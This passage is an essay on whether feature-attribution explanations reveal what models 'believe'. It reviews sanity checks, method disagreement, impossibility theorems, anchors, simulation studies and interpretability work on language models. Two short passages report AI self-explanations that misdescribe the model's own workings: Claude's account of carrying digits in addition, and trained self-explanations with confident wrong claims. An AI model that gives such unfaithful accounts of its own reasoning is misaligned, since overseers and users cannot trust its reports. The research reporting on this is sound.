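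Plain gradients passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers randomised, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. Someone who saw a crisp outline of a bird might conclude that the network recognises birds by their shape, even though the outline came from the photograph.

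Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the bird in one test photograph was still visible in the attribution map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their influence stayed similar. But when they included plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A belief such as "debt indicates default" has a direction, so the signed result is the one that matters for whether attributions show what a model believes, and a map that shows only size would hide this loss of correlation.

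In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned how much the test proves. They showed that maps of pure noise score very well, because two unrelated noisy maps look nothing alike. They also showed that randomising the top of a network can leave much of its behaviour intact. In one network with connections that copy signals past a layer, the scores for 1,000 kinds of object were still clearly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer. A faithful map of that network should therefore stay partly the same. When they instead blurred parts of the image in order of supposed importance and recorded how the output changed, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

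The results also depend on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks designed with several objects in each picture, and both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed the test on them. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Binder and colleagues accept its assumption that a good explanation should respond to the model's parameters, but they object to using the test alone to rank or reject methods.

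The methods most companies would use for credit or insurance can pass this test much more easily. Shapley values, QII and LIME are all calculated from the model's outputs, so a change in those outputs normally changes the attribution. For example, if the lender raised the weight that low income carries on its own from 0.2 to 0.3, our applicant's Shapley value for income would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. Passing is therefore very weak evidence that these methods predict anything.

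### Whether the methods agree

The lending example produced several sets of numbers for one refusal, and people who explain models at work often see the same thing. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

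All but one of the 25 people thought the numbers themselves were not comparable, because a LIME weight and a Shapley value measure different things. They cared more about whether the methods picked out the same top features (21 people), gave them the same signs (19) and put them in the same order (18). One person had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which bankruptcy contributed to the denial and one in which it favored approval.

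Krishna and colleagues turned these ideas into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

*agreement* = |top *k* of *A* ∩ top *k* of *B*| / *k*

If two methods each list five factors for Sarah and share three of them, their agreement is 0.6. Rank agreement is stricter, counting only shared factors in the same position. The researchers found that disagreement was common across types of model and data. They showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. People can also deliberately make attributions that hide an input's role, so a list without race on it doesn't prove that the model ignores race.

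Agreement between explanation methods is less reassuring when the methods share assumptions, as they often do. By these measures, LIME and Shapley values agree fully about our applicant, since both rank low income first and debt second, with the same signs. But both also rely on the same baseline, and changing it can reverse the ranking. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with the developer controlling how much disagreement remains. Agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right if the developer has trained the model to produce it.

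The same method can also give different answers when a developer trains the same kind of model twice. *Signal or noise?* studied neural networks that classify electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and all performed well, yet their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. The maps were also ambiguous, because when a map highlights the T-wave, a part of each heartbeat's trace, the network might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing, and each would be a different belief.

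### Models with the same attributions and different behaviour

Suppose the methods agree and nobody has retrained the model. Our applicant knows her risk is 0.7, the baseline is 0.1, and the Shapley values are 0.4 for low income and 0.2 for debt. She wants to know what would happen if she cleared her debt.

She can't tell, because very different models produce these numbers. The lender's actual formula is 0.1 + 0.2*I* + 0.4*ID*. A formula without an interaction, 0.1 + 0.4*I* + 0.2*D*, gives the same Shapley values, the same risk for her and the same risk for the baseline applicant. So does 0.1 + 0.7*I* + 0.5*D* − 0.6*ID*, in which each problem counts for less when the other is present.

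| Applicant | Actual model | No interaction | Negative interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, no debt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Higher income, debt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Low income, no debt | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Low income, debt | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Clearing the debt lowers her risk by 0.4 in the actual model and by 0.2 in the model without an interaction. In the model with a negative interaction, it raises her risk by 0.1. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk of 0.5 or more, she would get the loan under the actual model but not under either of the others.

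The attribution rules out very little. Her Shapley values come out at 0.4 and 0.2 only if a low-income applicant without debt has a risk exactly 0.2 higher than a higher-income applicant with debt. Her risk after clearing the debt could therefore be anything from 0.2 to 1. Integrated gradients have the same problem because, like Shapley values, they split an interaction between two yes-or-no inputs equally.

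The belief "debt indicates default" is true of the model without an interaction. In the actual model it is true only of people on low incomes, and in the model with a negative interaction it is false of those people. She can't tell from the attribution which of these applies, yet some of the interviewees in the credit-card study by Xuan and colleagues used a chart of influences to answer this kind of question.

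### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that the problem affects any method that is both complete (the attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline) and linear (adding two models together adds their attributions). This includes Shapley values, SHAP and integrated gradients.

The theorems also assume that the model could be any of a moderately rich class of functions, meaning functions that can bend several times as an input changes. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorems also require inputs that can take many values. Sarah's mileage fits this requirement better than the yes-or-no lending example, which illustrates the problem but isn't covered by the theorems.

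Suppose the baseline driver covers 700 miles a month, Sarah covers 800, and mileage doesn't interact with any other input. Completeness and linearity then imply that the attribution for mileage is the risk mileage adds at 800 miles minus the risk it adds at 700. The model's output at any other mileage can't affect the attribution.

| Miles per month | Steady model | Bending model |
|---|---|---|
| 700 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
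| 750 | +0.5 points | +2 points |
| 800 (Sarah) | +1 point | +1 point |
| 850 | +1.5 points | 0 |

Both models give Sarah's mileage an influence of plus one point. If she drives 50 miles less, her risk falls in the steady model and rises in the bending one. The same construction works when the baseline is a whole population instead of one driver. The attribution then depends on the average over that population, so someone can choose any behaviour for the model near Sarah and bend the curve far away from her until the average produces the attribution they want.

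The main idea of the proof is that any rule for reading attributions must treat these two models alike, because it receives the same number from both. If a person following the rule concludes 80% of the time that driving less will lower the risk, they will be right 80% of the time about the steady model and 20% of the time about the bending one. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would if the person ignored the attribution and tossed a weighted coin. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this argument to several uses of attributions, including describing how a model behaves near a case, finding out whether it relies on an irrelevant feature, and advising someone how to get a better result.

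The theorems are worst-case results. No reading rule is safe for every model in the class, but models that people actually train might behave more smoothly than the bending model. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, though, and common methods often performed close to random guessing.

The result doesn't apply to all attributions. If Sarah knows that her insurer's model is linear, she can divide her influence of one point by the 100 miles between her and the baseline. The resulting rate, a hundredth of a point per mile, holds at any mileage. The theorems also don't cover plain gradients, because they aren't complete. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a tiny change, but it can be wrong about a change of 50 miles if the curve bends within that distance.

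Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing the model directly. To find out whether driving 50 miles less would lower Sarah's predicted risk, the insurer can change 800 to 750, leave her other details alone and run the model once. To check that predicted risk rises steadily with mileage among drivers otherwise like her, it could run the model at 10-mile intervals from 700 to 900, which takes 21 runs. Many attribution methods need more runs than that to answer a vaguer question. The insurer could still miss a sharp bend between two tested mileages, though it can always test more points.

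This advice is more useful to an insurer than to its customers, who can't run the model. It also tends to produce explanations in the sensitivity style. But the insurer can still state the result as a belief, such as "the algorithm expects drivers like you to have more accidents if they drive further", and it will have tested that belief instead of inferring it from one number.

### Extensions of the result

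*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that a list with one number per input can't represent even some extremely simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It proposes assigning numbers to groups of inputs instead. A grouped explanation of our lending model would assign 0.2 to low income alone and 0.4 to low income combined with debt. These two numbers would reproduce every score in the table and distinguish the lender's model from the other two formulas. Grouped explanations can be long, however, because ten inputs can form 1,023 different groups.

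*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when some inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of the inputs can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete. Completeness here seems to mean ranking every input against every other without ties, which is different from the property in the earlier theorems. In the version of our lender's data where a missing loan history always goes with debt, one training run might produce a model that uses debt and another a model that uses loan history. The two would make identical predictions, but a faithful ranking would put debt above history for the first and below it for the second.

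According to the paper, such rankings can flip up to half the time, so a compliance report that cites income as the main reason for a refusal may be no more reliable than a coin toss. A developer can get a stable ranking by averaging over many retrained models and allowing ties. But the applicant's refusal came from a single model, which may not have used the inputs in the way the average ranking suggests.

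An attribution can also be true of the model and still suggest a false belief. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove irrelevant variation from another input. For example, suppose wages are higher in some regions because living costs are higher, and only income above the regional norm affects whether a person repays a loan. A good model would subtract a regional allowance from income. It would then predict a higher risk for applicants in expensive regions than for applicants with the same income elsewhere. An attribution method would report this effect of region, even though people in expensive regions are no more likely to default overall.

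Someone who restated the attribution as "the algorithm believes that people in expensive regions default more" would expect higher scores in those regions. The scores may not be higher, because people there also report higher incomes and the two effects cancel out. For the applicant, the belief would need a condition, such as "among people with the same income". The paper lists Shapley values, SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables.

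### Rules that state where they apply

Conditions of this kind are what a list of weights lacks, and some explanation methods provide them. In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who had developed LIME, proposed explanations called anchors. An anchor is an if-then rule, such as "if the applicant has a low income and existing debt, the model refuses the loan". Each rule has two numbers attached:

*precision* = P(the model gives the same result as in this case | the rule applies)

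*coverage* = P(the rule applies)

A rule's precision is how often the model's decision matches the rule among cases that satisfy the rule's conditions. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy them. The software tests conditions on altered versions of the case and looks for a rule that covers as many cases as possible while keeping precision above a chosen level, such as 95%. Like Shapley values, both figures depend on the population from which the software draws cases.

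Suppose again that half of all applicants have low incomes, half have debts, and the two are independent. For the lender's actual model, the rule "low income, so refuse" has a precision of 50%, because the model accepts low-income applicants without debts. Adding "and existing debt" raises the precision to 100% and cuts the coverage from 50% to 25%. For the model without an interaction, "low income, so refuse" is 100% precise, so the software would stop there. The two models therefore have different anchors, although their Shapley values are identical.

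If the anchor included only our applicant's low income, she would know that clearing her debt wouldn't get her the loan. If it also included her debt, clearing the debt would take her outside the rule, and an anchor can't be used to predict decisions there. If she knew that the search drops any condition it can, she could infer that at least some applicants with low incomes and no debt are accepted. With more inputs, though, she couldn't be sure of being one of them.

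Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found an example of this weakness in film reviews. A classifier had rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the classifier's rating of a version in which "teary" replaced that word. The anchor didn't help them because it applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet".

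Anchors still fit the belief reading better than weights do. Zerilli's three generalisations about prisoners are if-then rules. An anchor has the same form, but it also comes with figures for how widely it applies and how often it fails. Someone needs this information before applying a belief to another person, but it doesn't remove every difficulty in Zerilli's parole example. One rule might correctly classify 90% of well-behaved prisoners as low risk, and another might correctly classify 95% of prisoners with more than three earlier episodes as high risk. The 40-year-old with six episodes and good behaviour satisfies both rules, and the percentages don't settle his case because he could be an exception to either one.

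If a model has many interactions, the software may also find only short rules that often fail and long ones that cover very few people. Zerilli faces the same conflict between brevity and accuracy with beliefs, but with an anchor the reader can at least see it in the rule's precision and coverage.

### What people can predict with an explanation

None of this measures how well people predict the model in practice, since a reader might combine a poor explanation with common sense and still predict it quite well. In a forward simulation test, people study a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output on other inputs. In a counterfactual simulation test, they see one decision and predict what the model will do if the input changes.

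Hase and Bansal designed their experiment to avoid faults in earlier ones. In some of those, participants had to predict the model's output on the same cases that the explanations described, and a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted score, which reveals that output. Participants could also do well by guessing the correct label for each case, since a good model is usually right. Hase and Bansal therefore used separate cases for the test and made sure the model was wrong on half of them.

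The participants were 32 undergraduates with at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new ones. They next studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and again predicted the model's output on the same new cases. Any improvement should come from the explanations, although practice may also have helped. One model used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether film reviews were positive. Across both kinds of test, the researchers collected 2,166 responses.

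They compared LIME and anchors with three other kinds of explanation. Prototypes resemble the case-based style and show a typical similar case. Decision-boundary explanations resemble the sensitivity style and show a series of edits that would reverse the result. Composite explanations combine the other four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the *p*-value in brackets.

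| Explanation | Census records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 (0.014) | +0.99 (0.834) |
| Anchors | +5.01 (0.234) | +1.71 (0.704) |
| Prototypes | +1.68 (0.711) | +3.68 (0.421) |
| Decision boundary | +5.27 (0.271) | −1.93 (0.756) |
| Composite | +0.33 (0.952) | +3.80 (0.486) |

Only LIME on census records had a statistically significant effect. This is the most relevant result for credit and insurance, where the data also comes in tables of named features, and an improvement of 11 points would be useful. But the table contains ten comparisons, so even if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05, assuming the tests were independent. The confidence interval for LIME is also wide, from roughly 2 to 20 points.

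Anchors did worse than LIME on the census records, although it suits the belief reading better. The study was too small to show that the difference is real, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will predict better with a rule just because it looks more like a belief.

The participants also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the highest rated, at 5.10 out of 7 for census records, but hardly changed participants' accuracy on those records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that correct predictions were more common with higher-rated explanations. This is another reason to be careful with studies, like that of Binns and colleagues, that compare explanation styles by asking people what they think of them.

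### Placebo explanations

An explanation might help partly because it gives people something to look at. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, showed some of their 796 online participants a placebo, a bar chart of randomly generated influences. Others saw a chart of SHAP values or the weights of one of two kinds of linear model. In each of ten trials, participants compared explanations of two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York and picked the one they thought would be more accurate, rather than simulating either model's predictions. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings, so the right answer was always the New York model.

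| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features, some mostly empty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

SHAP beat the placebo by about seven percentage points overall, with most of the advantage in the version with more features. The placebo group scored 60.2% in that version, even though its chart contained no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, which would have been right in six of the ten trials in that version and five of ten in the other. Both placebo scores almost exactly match those rates. Without the placebo group, a researcher might have credited SHAP with all 19.5 points above chance in the version with more features, but the explanation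 probably contributed about nine.

In simulation studies, the fair baseline is people's accuracy without a real explanation, which this experiment shows can be well above 50%. The experiment doesn't show whether people could predict individual prices.

### Predicting language models

Most of the recent experiments are about language models, and many use a second language model in place of human participants. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, come closest to testing the belief reading, because they turned attributions into sentences. Three small language models, all released in 2024, answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and an attribution method found the words or sentences that most affected each answer. The researchers put these into a template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", and asked a judge, GPT-5-mini, to predict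 the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved the judge's predictions across 1,204 pairs of questions. Improvement is measured in percentage points of exactly correct predictions, and the ranges cover the three models.

| Explanation given to the judge | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
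| The same evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The model's justification after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

Single words, such as "Arthur" for a question about who patented an engine, were useless for predicting the model's next answer. Whole sentences helped much more. However, the prompts printed in the paper contain the questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the judge some of the text it needs to answer the next question, whether or not it reveals anything about the model.

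Hong and Roth partly controlled for this by giving the judge random sentences from the passage. For one of the models, Llama, these improved predictions by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so the attribution seemed to help. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge: when they replaced it with another language model, DeepSeek-R1, the improvement from the influential sentence shrank to 3.9 points.

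A similar doubt applies to step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the improvement came from information about the task that would help predict any competent model's answers. The fluent rewriting was based on the same evidence as the template but lost most of the benefit, which is a warning for anyone who wants to express attributions as natural-sounding beliefs.

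Studies of language models' self-explanations have produced conflicting results. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), tested human users and language-model judges with and without explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes those results as positive and also reports that self-explanations help predict the behaviour of leading models in seven domains.

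*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that, for unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of five simulators, which ranged from a small open model to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves produced explanations that helped the weaker simulators but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model acting as a simulator can bypass the explanation, so a high score may show only that the simulator is good at the task. The models wrote these explanations about themselves, so the findings are indirect evidence about calculated attributions, but tests of attributions that use a language model as the judge have the same problem.

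### Whether explanations meet Zerilli's standard

Zerilli's requirement of doing better than chance is too easy to meet if chance means a coin toss. In Hase and Bansal's experiment, before participants saw any explanations, they used the examples and their own common sense to predict the census model's decisions correctly about 71% of the time and the film-review model's about 63% of the time.

A more sensible requirement is that people predict better with the explanation than without it. LIME improved predictions for census records, subject to the doubts about multiple comparisons, but none of the explanations clearly did so for film reviews. In Hong and Roth's study, the quoted sentences improved predictions when the judge was a language model, though the size of the improvement varied fourfold between judges. These results give some support to Zerilli, at least for tables of named features.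 They don't justify assuming that an attribution will predict a particular model's decisions, and the impossibility theorems rule out any general guarantee.

The study participants also had advantages that customers lack. In the forward test they saw 16 explained cases, and the LIME explanations included the fitted model's intercept and predicted output as well as the weights. Sarah has one notice with five factors and no numbers. An insurer that wanted to claim that a belief about night driving predicts its model's decisions could test the claim on a few thousand other drivers and publish how often it held, much as an anchor comes with a stated precision.

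Zerilli also wants people to predict a model's decisions at least as well as they predict a person's from that person's explanations, but the researchers in these studies didn't measure this. Measuring it would take a comparable experiment in which people read a loan officer's or judge's reasons for some decisions and then predicted that person's next ones. Without one, we can't say whether an 11-point improvement is better or worse than what human explanations provide.

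## Looking for beliefs inside the model

Suppose Sarah's insurer tests the sentence "the algorithm believes that night driving indicates accidents" on a few thousand other drivers and finds that it predicts their scores well. On one view, that is enough for the algorithm to have the belief. On another, the sentence is only useful for predicting scores, because a belief must be a state inside the system that helps to produce its behaviour.

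### Fodor's realism and Dennett's patterns

The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the stricter view. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, describes it as the claim that beliefs and desires are "real, causally involved, determinately contentful states". Fodor also thought that the mind works in an inner code. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains that, on this theory, a person who believes that Clinton is a Democrat has an inner sentence with that meaning, which the mind processes in the way characteristic of beliefs.

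Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) sets a weaker requirement. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of 90. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, which makes five black squares, though random errors have changed some of the dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white and so on, with these exceptions" takes far fewer if there are few exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. He thinks beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour, because they let people predict it without knowing the physical details.

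A real pattern doesn't need a matching process behind it. Dennett made similar pictures with a second program, which scattered dots around five centres and then repeatedly sharpened the contrast. This produced squares with fairly clean edges, although the program had no instruction to draw squares. Fodor expects the mind to work like the first program, with a clean pattern underneath the errors, while Dennett thinks it could work like the second. Dennett still thinks beliefs have causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo because it leads more of them to believe that lunch is free.

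The two views differ on the lending model. If the lender replaced its formula with a table of the four possible risks, every applicant would get the same score. The generalisation "debt indicates default among people on low incomes" predicts both equally well, so Dennett has no reason to treat them differently. A realist would ask whether anything inside the system corresponds to that generalisation. The formula has a term for low income combined with debt, whereas the table has only four separate entries. Fodor would probably deny that either holds the belief, since neither contains anything like a sentence.

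Dennett's view makes it harder to challenge an algorithm's beliefs. He argues that two observers could attribute different beliefs to the same person, predict her behavior equally well in the long run and still disagree about a crucial case, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs are really hers. A customer and an insurer could disagree in the same way about what an algorithm believes.

### Reading a state and then changing it

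Much of the search for inner beliefs has concerned language models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain why they prefer looking inside these models to relying on behaviour. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, inspect and alter every number inside the model, which nobody can do with a brain.

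Researchers looking for beliefs inside a language model often begin with a probe, a separate model that they train to read something from the network's internal activity. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises the list at every layer. Researchers can run true and false sentences through the language model, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and record the numbers at one layer. They then train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only those numbers.

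A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the language model may not use it. To find out, researchers change the model's internal numbers and see how the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment by Marks and Tegmark (2023), who looked for a direction in the numbers that separated true statements from false ones. They asked a model whether a statement was true, then shifted its internal numbers from the true side towards the false side, or the reverse. If the answers consistently get worse, the model was probably using what the probe had found.

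The output should also change in the way the belief predicts, because almost any damage to a network can change its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers alter the internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to make it represent the claim as less true, a model that uses this belief should choose the newspaper. If it chooses the apple, the researchers may only have damaged the network.

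### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before researchers treat it as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) cites these conditions when explaining how it used probes to check whether models internally treat their own answers about sentience as true.

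Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be mostly right about things the model ought to know. Otherwise, the supposed beliefs can't help explain why the model performs well. Azaria and Mitchell's probes met this condition on sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

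An input attribution such as "+0.2 for debt" can't meet this condition, because it doesn't decode any state of the model that could be right or wrong about the world. Someone can restate it as "debt indicates default" and check that against repayment records, but this tests their sentence, not a state of the model.

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the model believes that penguins can fly, it should disbelieve that they can't. The readings for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should match. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers, since a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd and that it is even. But coherence alone doesn't show that the readings measure belief, because readings of another property, such as whether most Westerners believe a statement, can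 be coherent too.

Comparing attributions across cases is an unreliable test of whether a model's beliefs are coherent, because even the lending model's single formula can seem to hold conflicting beliefs about debt.

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The requirement is partly for the researchers' convenience, since they couldn't find out what the model believed about a new subject if every subject needed its own probe. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity, citing Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. An attribution can't test for uniformity either, because night driving could raise every driver's predicted risk even if the network processed it differently for young and old drivers.

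The use condition requires the model to rely on the state when it produces an output, as someone relies on a belief. Attribution comes closest to this condition, because "influence" sounds much like "use". But a large influence for night driving shows only that the model uses the input. To show that it uses a belief about night driving, researchers would have to keep the input the same, change the internal state and see whether the score changed.

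These conditions are hard to apply to the scoring network Sarah's insurer uses, because it doesn't process sentences that it could mark as true or false. The beliefs Zerilli calls built-in are in the network's parameters, which are the same for every driver, whereas a probe reads activity that changes with each input. A probe might find a state that distinguishes commuters from other drivers, but it wouldn't find "night driving indicates accidents" in the same way.

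### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced some of the steps inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". The model might have got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Ranking the input words by influence can't show which happened, because "Dallas" and "capital" would probably rank highly in both cases, and "Texas" isn't in the prompt.

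Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one typically takes part in several unrelated tasks. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a replacement for part of the network, using a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). The replacement had 30 million units. Few were active at once, and many corresponded to a recognisable concept. The researchers call these units "features", but they are inside the network and are not input variables.

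Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph of the units that were active on the Dallas prompt, showing which units raised the activity of which others. They removed the minor units and grouped the rest by meaning. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

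The graph describes the replacement, so the researchers then tested it by changing the activity of the original model.

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" became less active, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" became less active, and "Texas" hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer was no longer a capital |
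| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the California units by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the most convincing of the four tests because random damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of California. Some other swaps required activating the replacement units more strongly, particularly when the replacement wasn't an American state.

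This is good evidence that the model used a state standing for Texas. But the state is not a belief that Dallas is in Texas, because "Texas" by itself can't be true or false. The link from "Dallas" to "Texas" is a better candidate for that belief. Lindsey and colleagues can estimate some links that hold regardless of the prompt, and these are closer to Zerilli's learned generalisations. For example, units for particular dangers feed into units for harmful requests, which feed into refusals.

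The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Even in those, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method takes the original network's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The way the researchers run some tests on internal units guarantees agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

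### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the answer's last digit, 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools.

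Lindsey and colleagues repeated the tracing with the question worded as it was in that conversation and found the same two paths. The model's explanation therefore seems to have been wrong about the method, though that doesn't make it a lie. They suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training data.

Input influence can't distinguish a program that carries digits from one that combines two paths. Measured from a baseline of 0 + 0, the Shapley values are 36 and 59 for any program that adds correctly, including one that looks the sum up in a table. The description "it believes that 36 and 59 make 95" also predicts the output of all three equally well. The difference would matter only if the program made a mistake. One that failed to carry the 1 would answer 85, while one whose rough estimate was too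 high might answer 105.

The units for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 were also active in less obvious places. In one case, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced these units with ones for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This gives some support to uniformity, at least for one small piece of arithmetic. The model's answers to 36 + 59 alone could not have provided this evidence.

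### Whether such states are beliefs

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic case for inner beliefs. The researchers gave two older models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B, prompts containing a false claim that contradicted something the model knew. For example, a prompt might say that, according to the BBC, New York is the capital of France, and then ask for the capital.

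While the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal states into a separate prompt that made it describe them in words. To measure how dominant each idea was, they counted how often "Paris" or "New York" appeared in these descriptions and averaged over all layers and positions. The final answer tended to match the more dominant idea. When they strengthened a chosen idea inside the model, it gave the corresponding answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the test.

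These results support the condition of use, but the researchers define a belief very broadly, as any concept that emerges inside the model in response to an input. By this definition, a model that considers New York only to reject it also has a New York "belief". To reduce this problem, they average the measure over all of the model's reasoning. But the model is writing about the two cities as it reasons, so the measure may partly reflect the text it is producing.

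In an abstract for PhAI (2025), Curtis-Trudel and Lennon describe a view that combines two claims. The first is that having a belief means having an internal representation with the right content, and the second is that language models have such representations. Experiments like these bear mainly on the second claim. Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept every result and still deny that a belief has to be an inner representation.

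Other philosophers doubt that the evidence shows representations at all. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that scientists aren't justified in treating individual units or layers as standing for individual things, because a network represents its subject mostly as a whole. The later California swap counts against the most general form of this argument, but it involved groups of units chosen from a successful case. In *Intro to the Symposium*, Sprevak and Fallon describe a related objection about neuroscience by Krakauer and Ramsey, who argue that calling a brain state a representation often explains no more than calling it a causal mediator, a link between cause and effect. A sceptic could likewise say that the "Texas" units connect Dallas to Austin without being about Texas.

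Some of the best new evidence for the predictive view doesn't involve looking inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number, *z*, for how strongly it believed that, say, the patient had the disease. They then used *z* to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula was:

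logit P(yes) = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

The logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds, and *a* and *b* are fixed for each question. This restriction matters because one number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

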